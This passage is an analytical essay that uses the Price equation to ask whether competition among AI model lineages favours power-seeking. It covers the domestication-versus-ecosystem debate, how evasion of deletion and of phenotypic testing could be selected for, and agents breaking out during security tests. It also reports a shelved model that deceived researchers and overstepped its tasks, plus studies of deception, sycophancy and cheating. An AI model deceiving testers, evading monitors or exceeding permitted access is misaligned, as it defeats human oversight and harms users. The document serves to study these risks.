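But developers are more likely to borrow from a successful rival than from the average. Suppose A, B and C each take 20% of their successor's score from D, the fastest-growing lineage, perhaps by training on its output. Their successors score 0.12, 0.16 and 0.24, while D's stays at 0.40. The slope is again exactly 0.8, but the average score rises by 0.061, more than six times the rise from selection with perfect copying. The breeder's equation accounts for only 0.0074 of this. The other 0.054 comes from E(Δz), the term the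 breeder's equation sets to zero.

Borrowing between lineages can therefore weaken selection between them while spreading a successful lineage's traits much faster. If D's rivals copied only its coding skill, they might not pick up its power-seeking. And if the fastest-growing lineage were the least power-seeking, borrowing from it would lower the population's average power-seeking.

Borrowing also makes the Price equation harder to apply. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* notes that assumptions about how parents and offspring correspond limit the ordinary equation's scope. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's extension loosens these assumptions by counting links between older and newer members of a population. It can therefore cover a merged model, which has two links, one to each parent, and a newcomer, which has none. A third term corrects for any relationship between a model's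 score and its number of links, since models with more links would otherwise be given too much weight.

An analyst can avoid the correction for merged models by giving each model's parents weights that add up to one. Suppose developers merge the successors of C and D into a model that scores 0.30 and holds their combined 32% of use. The average score then rises by 0.0164. If C and D have equal weights, the selection term is 0.0164 and the transmission term is zero. If the analyst weights them in proportion to the use each would have had on its own, 61% for C and 39% for D, the selection term is 0.0093 and the transmission term is 0.0071.

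The same weights affect *h*, because the natural comparison for a model with several parents is the weighted average of their scores. For a merged model, the proportions in which developers combined the parents' parameters are a reasonable starting point. No such figure exists for a model trained on web text, its predecessor's output and a competitor's published reasoning. Anyone estimating *h* would have to choose a rule for the weights before looking at the scores, because they could otherwise pick one that made inheritance look as strong or weak as they liked.

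## Who decides which lineages grow

A lineage can grow because customers give it more work or pay more for it, because it gets more chips, because someone makes more copies of it, or because developers build more models from it. These kinds of growth often go together, but not always, and measuring one instead of another can reverse the sign of the selection term. Different people control them, so the choice of measure also affects who counts as doing the selecting.

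### What to count

In the four-lineage example, selection raises average power-seeking by 0.0093 per generation if the growth factors measure use. Lineage D, which has the highest power-seeking score, gets 40% more work from its customers. Suppose D's growth factor depends on what the analyst counts, but the starting shares and the other three growth factors do not.

| Measure of growth | What happens to D | D's growth factor | Selection term |
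|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Customers give it 40% more work | 1.40 | 0.0093 |
| Revenue | It also cuts its price by 30% | 0.98 | −0.0009 |
| Copies | Faster software lets the same number of copies do the extra work | 1.00 | −0.0004 |
| Compute | Its agents' needless computing rises from 25% to 50% on top of what their work requires | 1.68 | 0.0156 |
| Derived models | Its weights are private, so outsiders can build nothing from it | none (D drops out) | 0.0020 |

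Revenue and use give opposite results because D won its extra work by cutting its price. Use is the better guide to how much power-seeking happens now, but revenue may be the better guide to which lineages will have well-funded successors. A count of derived models shows how far a tendency could spread into other companies' products, though it omits all models with private weights, however widely used.

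When growth is measured in compute, an agent that seizes processors can raise both its power-seeking score and its lineage's growth. In the table, this makes the selection term about two thirds larger. D does run on the extra processors, but no customer or manager chose to provide them.

Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, defines a selection process by the competing units, the population they compete in, the trait and the chosen measure of success, and calls that measure the "target" of selection. Two analysts who measure success differently are therefore studying different selection processes, and both can be right.

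*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival and evasion as possible sources of selection on AI agents. Engineers choose the rewards and benchmarks, and customers' choices produce the engagement and sales. But survival and evasion can favour some agents over others without anyone choosing.

### Breeding AI as people bred dogs

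Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AI covers both natural selection and deliberate breeding, since both meet Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich agree that both do, but argue that which traits spread depends on which of the two is at work. In the wild, animals that look after themselves usually leave more offspring. Breeders of many kinds of dog wanted meek, obedient animals, so they killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. All three of Lewontin's conditions held, and the dogs became less aggressive. In the Price equation's terms, the breeders made the covariance between aggression and fitness negative.

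Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models have so far been thoroughly domesticated, because people have decided which ones to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. Domestication doesn't make AI models safe, as Boudry and Friederich stress, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality.

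Buyers also act as breeders, because their choices affect which lineages grow. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, where airlines competed hard, yet flying became much safer because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

The comparison with airlines is weaker for power-seeking. Passengers are harmed in a crash, so they have a strong reason to avoid a dangerous airline. But an agent that takes more access than it needs may finish its owner's job sooner while the harm falls on someone else, and then the buyer has little reason to reject it. The dog analogy can't show whether buyers would reject such agents, but market experiments can test this.

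### Breeder and ecosystem selection

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the domestication analogy is falsely reassuring. Their April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) is about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens.

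Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, is an example of ecosystem selection. Its programs compete for memory and processing time, and no one sets a criterion for success. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* recounts that such worlds have produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception, all inside a sealed computer environment.

Müller and colleagues argue that even a breeder can lose control. Farmers selected for traits that did not affect their control over an animal's reproduction, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape. Boudry's counterexample is chess computers, which have improved for decades without becoming any harder to control.

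Chess is a poor test, though, because skill at chess is no use outside the game. The skills that make an agent good at administering computers would also help it get past a restriction. Still, Boudry is right that ability and inclination are separate. An agent could become far more capable of taking access it doesn't need while its power-seeking score stayed low.

The other argument concerns imperfect control of reproduction. Müller and colleagues expect attempts to suppress self-copying AI to favour whatever evades them, just as antibiotics kill most bacteria and so favour the resistant ones. For example, suppose a million unauthorised copies of an agent are running, one in a thousand of them is a variant that hides better, and each copy leaves 20 new copies per generation. If defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the hiders, the ordinary copies have a growth factor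 of 0.2 and the hiders a growth factor of 2.

After three generations only about 16,000 copies are left, and half of them are hiders, though the defenders appear to be winning. By the tenth generation there are again more than a million copies, nearly all of them hiders.

The institute's announcement says control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". The calculation supports a slightly weaker requirement, that defenders keep every variant's growth factor below 1, including variants that have not appeared yet. If the defenders deleted 96% of the hiders, for example, the hiders' growth factor would be 0.8. Selection would still favour hiding, but both kinds would die out. The requirement is still very demanding, because control fails if even one variant exceeds the limit.

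Selection for evasion can also happen inside a company, even if no model copies itself. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) raises this worry about "phenotypic" evaluation. Developers can increasingly judge a complex system only by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose a lab tests 100 candidate models that overstep openly and 100 that overstep only in situations the tests seldom include. If the tests catch 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, 10 from the first and 70 from the second will pass. Testing has then removed 60% of the bad candidates, but 70 of the 80 left are the kind it tends to miss.

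Boudry and Friederich had considered a related objection, that a selfish model might hide its motives from the people selecting it. They answered that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their answer works against a model that schemes to survive, but the 70 candidates can get past selection without any motives if their failures are in places where nobody looked.

### How close an ecosystem is

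Boudry's *Domesticated, not feral*, a commentary on the PNAS paper, appeared in the same journal in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous but called the paper's assessment of how close it is "overstated". His longer essay discusses one of the paper's main examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and successful versions produce further versions. Boudry points out that success there means scoring well on coding benchmarks that people chose, so on this reading the system is still a breeding programme.

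Open models are a harder case because anyone can copy and modify them. Müller and colleagues argue that many users, hobbyists and competitors then shape a model's fitness, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. A company might select for docility, and a platform might then select the same model's descendants for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without central direction, and that breeders with different tastes should pull a population in different directions.

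That is convincing for traits that serve one particular purpose, but less so for a trait that helps with many. A platform that wants engagement, a criminal who wants passwords and a company that wants faster results have little in common, but each might keep the agent that gains the most access. Boudry also insists that harm from such agents would come from human intentions rather than blind evolution. This matters for deciding who is responsible, but it doesn't affect the selection term, which is the same whoever or whatever makes a lineage grow.

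In the reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that they make a move to ecosystem selection possible. They also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible damage.

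In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that the principle tends to leave out the harm that caution can do. He notes that several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more of them. He does take seriously a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks. He mostly concedes the point about phenotypic evaluation, agreeing that it carries some risk, but he observes that breeders managed without genetics for millennia.

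The two sides agree more than the exchange suggests. Both distinguish controlled breeding from blind selection, think blind selection among AI agents would be dangerous, and would ban the release of self-replicating agents. Boudry even thinks such a release will probably happen eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, with no permanent winner, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But many parasites need living hosts, while self-copying AI would need chips and electricity, so the comparison holds only as long as the AI needs people to supply them.

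Rana and Singh offer a way to make the remaining disagreement measurable. They would check an AI deployment for five properties:

- it can create new instances of itself;
- prompts, memories, code or other features persist from one instance to the next;
- something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification;
- something selects among the variants;
- the agents can reach outside resources such as browsers, cloud computers or robots.

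In 2026, AI agents entered external computer systems during security tests, in one case breaking into Hugging Face. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay describes that break-in as functional self-preservation and replication, and treats it as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI has collapsed.

The incidents are strong evidence for the last property on the list, access to outside resources, and they show that containment can fail. They make ecosystem selection easier to imagine, but they aren't examples of it. For ecosystem selection to begin, agents would have to leave copies that kept running and made further copies, with differences that the later copies inherited. An agent can break into a system without reproducing, and the comment itself describes the environments these agents set up as short-lived.

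### Selection inside labs and between them

Today, people inside a lab decide which model versions to run, while customers and investors largely decide how fast the lab as a whole grows. A two-level form of the Price equation separates the effects of these two sets of decisions.

Start by treating each lab as a single unit, with the average score and average growth factor of its versions:

mean w × change in mean z = Cov(lab's w, lab's z) + E(lab's w × change in lab's z)

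A lab's average score can change because some of its versions grow faster than others. The Price equation therefore applies inside each lab as well. If each version keeps its own score, it gives

lab's w × change in lab's z = Cov(w, z) among that lab's versions

Substituting this into the last term above gives

mean w × change in mean z = Cov between labs + average Cov within labs

*The Price Equation Program* describes the same two parts as change from selection between groups and change from selection among individuals within groups.

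Now suppose two labs of equal size each run two equally used versions.

| | Score *z* | Growth factor *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1, cautious version | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Lab 1, bolder version | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Lab 1, average | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Lab 2, cautious version | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Lab 2, bolder version | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Lab 2, average | 0.4 | 1.2 |

In each lab, the cautious version's score is 0.1 below the lab average and its growth factor is 0.1 above the lab average, while the reverse is true of the bolder version. The covariance within each lab is therefore −0.01. Lab 2 is 0.1 above the overall average in both score and growth, and Lab 1 is 0.1 below in both, so the covariance between labs is +0.01. The two covariances cancel, and the average score stays at 0.30.

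Average power-seeking nevertheless fell within both labs, from 0.20 to 0.19 at Lab 1 and from 0.40 to about 0.39 at Lab 2, but Lab 2's share of use rose from 50% to 55%. If Lab 2's versions had grown slightly faster, with growth factors of 1.4 and 1.2, the overall average would have risen by about 0.004. Each lab could then truthfully report that its own models had become less power-seeking on average, even though the population as a whole had become more so.

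The domestication argument does not account for selection between labs. Boudry expects better behaviour partly because labs retrain models that appear deceptive. This is evidence about selection within labs, and it could be correct even if selection between labs favoured worse behaviour. Conversely, if the lab whose models had the highest average power-seeking score grew quickly, that would not show that labs were failing to select against power-seeking among their own models.

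The between-lab covariance does not show why Lab 2 grew, either. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026), a review of 94 studies of selection at several levels, warns that splitting a change into between-group and within-group parts does not by itself reveal the level at which selection acts. Selection among individuals can also create differences between groups. If customers chose each version only for its abilities and ignored who made it, Lab 2 could still grow faster because its versions were more able.

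An alternative called contextual analysis may sometimes represent the causes better. It relates each individual's growth to both its own trait and its group's average. In the example, the slope is −1 for a version's own score and +2 for its lab's average. The second slope is needed because two versions both score 0.3 but have growth factors of 0.9 and 1.3. Something else about their labs must account for the gap. It could be sales staff, brand or better models, but two labs are too few to tell.

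Gardner notes that biologists sometimes measure a group's fitness by counting its new members and sometimes by counting the new groups it founds. If use of a lab's models doubles but the lab produces no spin-off company, it has grown twofold by the first measure and founded nothing by the second. To calculate the average score across all use, fitness must be measured as growth in use.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

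OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates selection inside a lab. The model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says the model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks. The model was also expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so the decision probably had a commercial cost.

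Boudry and Friederich predicted this, since they expected developers to try to weed out models that showed signs of deceitfulness. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's benchmark. Selection inside the lab could help explain the low rate, but so could better training.

Where the decision appears in the Price equation depends on how the population is defined. GPT-6.1 Astra had no public use, so its share is zero in a calculation based on public use. The decision then affects only the transmission term, through the score of whichever model OpenAI releases next. It would count as selection if the population were all the versions running inside the company. For example, suppose a lab splits its internal computing equally between candidates that score 0.1 and 0.3, then drops the higher-scoring one and gives all the computing to the other. The growth factors are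 2 for the lower-scoring candidate and 0 for the higher-scoring one, so selection lowers the average score from 0.2 to 0.1.

Shelving a model can also affect selection between labs, because customers who want a more capable agent may go elsewhere. Suppose a lab with 30% of all use shelves a release that would have raised its score by 0.1, which keeps the overall average 0.03 lower. If the delay also moves 5% of all use to a rival that scores 0.3 higher, the average rises by 0.015, cancelling half of the benefit.

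The episode also counts against Boudry's argument in *What Does AI Want?* that "deception" by a language model is only apparent, partly because the model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone once deployed. Before deployment, at least, a model's spread can depend on what its developers detect. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public because its tests caught the model's behaviour. A version that behaved just as badly but showed it less often in testing would have had a better chance of release, whether or not it had any stake in the outcome.

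## Whether power-seeking goes with market success

Hendrycks expects owners to keep agents that gain influence and resources, because such agents get more done. Boudry and Friederich expect buyers to avoid AI systems that cause trouble. In terms of the Price equation, they disagree about the sign of Cov(w, z), the covariance of growth and power-seeking score. Only measuring this covariance can settle the disagreement, and nobody appears to have done so for AI models.

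Researchers have tested whether audiences and users reward deception and flattery. These traits differ from power-seeking, because a model that invents a product feature or praises a bad plan has not taken any access or resources that its task doesn't allow. But the experiments show whether a market can reward behaviour that few people would say they want, and roughly how large the reward is.

### Models trained to please an audience

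El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes and attention. The models wrote competing versions of sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each message, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people with different life stories, who commented on the versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them chose. In a second method, the model also learned to predict their comments.

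Training made the models somewhat more persuasive. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the 55.9% in simulation. GPT-4o checked the messages against their sources for false or harmful content. The table gives results for the second training method. Its last column is based on the assumption that the original and trained versions each start with half the market and that the trained version's win rate becomes its new share.

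| Behaviour | Model | Rate before training | Rate after | Win rate against the original | Implied selection term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | 50.5% | 0.00002 |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | 55.9% | 0.0002 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | 53.0% | 0.0005 |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 54.9% | 0.0006 |
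| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | 57.5% | 0.0024 |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | 52.4% | −0.0005 |

Five of the six selection terms are positive, but all are small. Even the largest would take about four generations to raise the average rate of disinformation by one percentage point. Training the Qwen model for engagement, which belongs to the transmission term, raised its rate by 3.1 points in one step, thirteen times the largest selection term. So if competition makes AI models more deceptive, it may do so less by shifting customers between models than by giving developers a reason to train successors differently.

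Some of the paper's headline numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches in a test of 1,024 products. It comes entirely from one of three runs, with no difference between the original and trained models in the other two. The increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49 in 1,024, is much harder to dismiss.

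El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age, income and education instead of life stories. Harmful content increased in 13 of 20 combinations of model, training method and behaviour, compared with 18 for the life-story audience. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose every time with both audiences, but with the new audience, the average change in election disinformation was zero and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

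The simulated customers also had no way to check a claim, return a product or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge. Comparing models before and after training also doesn't show that the false messages won over customers. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case left out the material, while a trained version praised its soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. Customers may have liked detailed pitches, and some invented details may have increased as a correlated response.

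### A taste for flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. Both figures held in a study of hypothetical chats and in a study of live ones.

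Choices are stronger evidence than stated intentions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then pick the one they would most like to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic system 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. If the three systems had started with equal shares of a fixed market and everyone had acted on their choice, the sycophantic system's growth factor would have been 1.64. People who chose it tended to report that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other systems to name useful advice as an advantage of their choice.

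*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by contrast, found that participants, if anything, liked an ordinary chatbot less when it was made more sycophantic. They also preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, asking for it 5.6 percentage points more often, but not because of extra sycophancy. The paper suggests that companies may already have tuned their models to the level of sycophancy users like.

The three results fit together if a model's appeal rises with flattery up to a point and then falls. Selection would then push the average level of flattery towards that point from either side. Power-seeking could plausibly work the same way, since users would tire of an agent that never takes the initiative and be alarmed by one that takes passwords without permission.

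When growth peaks at an intermediate score, the sign of the covariance between score and growth depends on which lineages are in the market. Suppose a lineage with score *z* has a growth factor of 1 + *z* − 2.5*z*², which is highest at *z* = 0.2. For lineages A, B and C from the earlier example, whose scores run from 0.05 to 0.20, the selection term is +0.0012. Adding lineage D, with a score of 0.40, changes it to −0.0006. An experiment that compared only timid agents with moderately bold ones would find that customers reward boldness, but that finding would not hold for agents as bold as D.

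Developers also train models on records of which answers people prefer, so a taste for flattery could enter that way. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked for it in three collections of such records, taking into account whether the user was right. The preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Part of the apparent taste for flattery is therefore a preference for agreement when the user is right. A study could similarly overcount power-seeking by including cases where an agent used access that its task required.

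### Costs to the buyer

A misleading sales pitch helps the company that deploys the model and hurts somebody else, but an agent that oversteps its permissions can hurt its own user, which gives the user a reason to drop it. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier labelled 1,566 of them as overeagerness, 622 as destructive actions, 237 as unauthorised access and 49 as misuse of credentials, and some complaints got several labels. It rated 618 as taking real effort to recover from and another 121 as irreversible or critical.

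These reports are unverified and come from people annoyed enough to post. They can't give a rate of misbehaviour because they don't include a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. They also don't show how many users then changed models. Selection against power-seeking requires users to move towards models that score lower on it, so a user who is harmed and complains but stays with the same model doesn't contribute to it.

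That requires customers to know which models those are, and asking the agent is not enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning. Independent scores could help, but Faisal notes that most safety data still comes from developers. The penalty for overstepping may therefore grow as outside tests become more common, even if customers' preferences stay the same.

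A developer can also penalize a product before customers see it, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but that shows how much the developer values reliability, not whether customers will pay for it.

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models process the most text on the platform but struggle to turn that traffic into revenue, while foreign rivals remain strong in high-value work that customers pay for. Those customers may be paying for reliability where mistakes are expensive, but they may equally be paying for capability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models cheat least in Gray Swan's tests and also lead a major capability index, so we can't separate the two explanations using their sales alone.

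### How strongly markets select

Economists have applied the mathematics of selection to companies for decades. *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (Metcalfe, 1994) applies a version of Fisher's theorem to competing firms. If firms with lower costs than average gain market share, average efficiency rises at a rate that depends on how much firms differ. This variance also changes, at a rate that depends on how skewed the distribution is. That skew is why selection sped up at first in the four-lineage projection, where the fastest-growing lineage started out rare.

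If customers prefer moderately bold agents, selection could keep removing the most timid and the most reckless while average power-seeking hardly changed. Andersen and Holm point out that economists in this tradition have mostly equated evolution with a change in the average, so evolution seems to end when the average stops changing.

Markets appear to select only weakly, even on efficiency. In *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth* (2015), Dosi, Moschella and colleagues studied manufacturing in France, Germany, the UK and the US. They split each industry's productivity growth into improvement inside firms and shifts in market share between firms, much as the Price equation separates transmission from selection. Improvement inside firms accounted for more of the growth. They also found only a weak relationship between a firm's productivity and its growth in all four countries,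 though selection was stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

*Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (Secchi, 2010) similarly reports that more efficient Italian and French industrial firms were persistently more profitable but grew little or no faster. An efficient firm may lack the money to expand, or its owners may not want to.

If markets reward efficiency this weakly, they probably reward power-seeking even more weakly, since power-seeking would have to help customers and that help would then have to increase growth. If the correlation between growth and power-seeking were 0.1 instead of the 0.79 in the four-lineage example, with the same spreads, the selection term would fall from 0.0093 to 0.0012.

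But AI users switch suppliers much more easily than buyers of steel or cars do. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 7.18 trillion tokens in late November 2025 to 210 trillion a year later, according to Yicai Global. Over the same year, the number of Chinese models among the top nine rose from one to six. DoNews (2026) says in *周Token消耗榜*, a Chinese-language weekly ranking of token use, that one DeepSeek model rose partly because developers could switch to it without changing their code.

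Easy switching makes growth factors vary more, which raises the limit on how strong selection can be, but it doesn't by itself link growth to power-seeking. If customers constantly switch based on price, the market's composition can change completely in a year, while average power-seeking changes only by chance.

### Selection through a correlated trait

Customers can dislike power-seeking and still end up with more of it if it comes with something they want. The covariance between fitness and power-seeking, Cov(w, z), combines the effect of their dislike with the effect of the trait they want. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, introduced a way to separate such effects by regressing fitness on several traits at once. Frank's two-part division of Cov(w, z) works the same way. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson 2023) credits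 Lande and Arnold with inspiring "a cottage industry of field studies".

Combined with inheritance, the method gives the equation that Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) write as

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the changes in the averages of all the traits. β lists the selection gradients, each of which is the slope of relative growth (*w* divided by its mean) on one trait when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of the traits' heritable variances and covariances. With only power-seeking and capability, the line for power-seeking is

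change in power-seeking = heritable variance of power-seeking × gradient on power-seeking + heritable covariance of the two traits × gradient on capability

In standard units, each trait has a variance of 1, and the covariance of the two traits is their correlation, *r*. With full inheritance, the equation becomes

change in power-seeking = gradient on power-seeking + *r* × gradient on capability

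Suppose the market rewards capability at 0.10 and penalises power-seeking at 0.03. Then a model one standard deviation more capable than others with the same power-seeking score has a growth factor higher by 10% of the average, and a model one standard deviation more power-seeking than equally capable models has a growth factor lower by 3% of the average.

| Correlation *r* | Direct effect of the penalty | Effect through capability | Change in average power-seeking |
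|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| 0.3 | −0.03 | +0.03 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| −0.3 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

At a correlation of 0.5, power-seeking rises by 0.02 standard deviations per generation, even though every customer prefers less of it. It falls by 0.01 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.2, and stays constant if the correlation equals the penalty divided by the reward, which is 0.3 here. In the four-lineage example, the standard deviation is 0.105, so a rise of 0.02 standard deviations would add 0.0021 to the average score per generation, less than a quarter of that example's selection term.

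Biologists have measured reversals of this kind in insects. In one study, an insect with a large thorax was more likely to survive than others that matched it in their other dimensions. Yet survivors did not have larger thoraxes on average, because a large thorax usually came with large wings, and selection strongly favoured smaller wings.

When inheritance is partial, average power-seeking can fall in the long run even if customers' choices raise it within a generation. The heritable covariance is the covariance between a predecessor's capability and its successor's power-seeking, and it can be much smaller than the covariance within a single generation. Suppose developers carry capability forward but retrain behaviour, so that the heritable variance of power-seeking is 0.4 and the heritable covariance is 0.1. With the same market and a correlation of 0.5 among current models, customers'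 choices raise average power-seeking by 0.02 within the generation, but the lasting change is 0.4 × (−0.03) + 0.1 × 0.10 = −0.002, a slight fall.

*Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* describes two common problems with the method. Traits can be so closely correlated that a regression can't separate their effects, and outside factors can affect fitness without appearing in the data.

For AI, price is an obvious outside factor. DoNews reports that weekly use of MiniMax's M3.1 Flash fell from 13.70 trillion tokens to 6.23 trillion when its free period ended, a growth factor of 0.45, though the model and its tendencies were presumably unchanged. If cheap models also overstepped more, a regression that left out price would attribute their popularity to overstepping.

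Differences in price may also make the reward for capability smaller than 0.10 when growth is measured in tokens. The DeepSeek model that held about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic at the start of November scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's capability index, far behind the leaders. DoNews takes its popularity as a sign that it is good value and suits agents that repeat the same operations many times. If the reward for capability were 0.04 instead of 0.10, the same penalty of 0.03 would keep power-seeking from rising unless the correlation exceeded 0.75.

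### Whether capable models seek more power

The best current evidence on the correlation is about cheating, which AISI found had no clear link to capability. If the same were true of power-seeking, *r* would be near zero, and the invented market would lower average power-seeking by about 0.03 standard deviations per generation.

Gray Swan's results hint at a negative correlation between power-seeking and market success. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to DoNews, these companies' models also took the top five places in the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's index, which put the best open model 26 points behind the best closed one. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst cheaters, although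 closed models from xAI and Google had the two highest rates.

A negative correlation would mean that customers who care only about capability still reduce cheating. But the pattern probably comes largely from two companies that spend heavily on both capability and safety training. If training methods explain most of the differences in cheating, as AISI suspects, the correlation results from developers' decisions and could change within a generation or two. A cheaper rival that matched the leaders' abilities without their safety training would raise the correlation.

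Released models are also a biased sample. When developers hold back models that are both capable and badly behaved, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the correlation between capability and bad behavior is lower among released models than among all the models developers build. Customers can choose only among released models, so selection in the market should be calculated from those, but the same sample would be the wrong one for predicting what would happen if developers relaxed their standards.

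Good behaviour also consists of several traits, which don't always occur together. Faisal notes that Google's newest models cheated more often than OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest, but were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted in the material they read. Low cheating rates also did not go with low power-seeking in the *SysAdmin* tests. A capable model could therefore cheat rarely and still tend to accumulate access, and no one seems to have published a correlation between capability and that tendency.

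Even if the correlation were zero, more capable models could do more harm, because *z* measures how often a model oversteps, not how seriously. AISI warns that a more capable model might overstep in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

### What usage data can add

Estimating Cov(w, z) directly requires usage figures and power-seeking scores for the same models. Public data include many usage figures but very few power-seeking scores. Low-cost models such as Tencent's Hy4 preview, GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash were among the leaders in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* in early September 2026, while power-seeking tests have mostly covered better-known flagship models or older releases.

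Usage figures alone don't show whether selection favours power-seeking, because the sign of the selection term depends on the missing scores. DeepSeek's two leading models processed 80.4 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November, according to Yicai Global. The reported growth rates imply that their combined share rose from 36.9% to 38.3% in a week. If all other traffic counts as one lineage, the selection term for that week is the gain in share, 0.014, multiplied by DeepSeek's score minus the score for all other models. It would be +0.0028 if the DeepSeek models scored 0.2 higher than the rest and −0.0028 if they scored 0.2 lower.

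Without the scores, even the sign is unknown. One week is also far too short to extrapolate from. At the start of November, use of DeepSeek's newest version had grown by 43% in a week, but much of that growth came from customers switching from the previous version. DoNews puts the two versions' combined growth at 22%. An analyst who treated each version as a separate lineage would greatly overestimate how fast DeepSeek was growing.

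OpenRouter's traffic data is also a poor sample of the whole market. It leaves out use through developers' own services and apps, as well as requests that users keep private. OpenRouter cautions that models differ in how many tokens they use, so a higher total does not necessarily mean that customers prefer a model.

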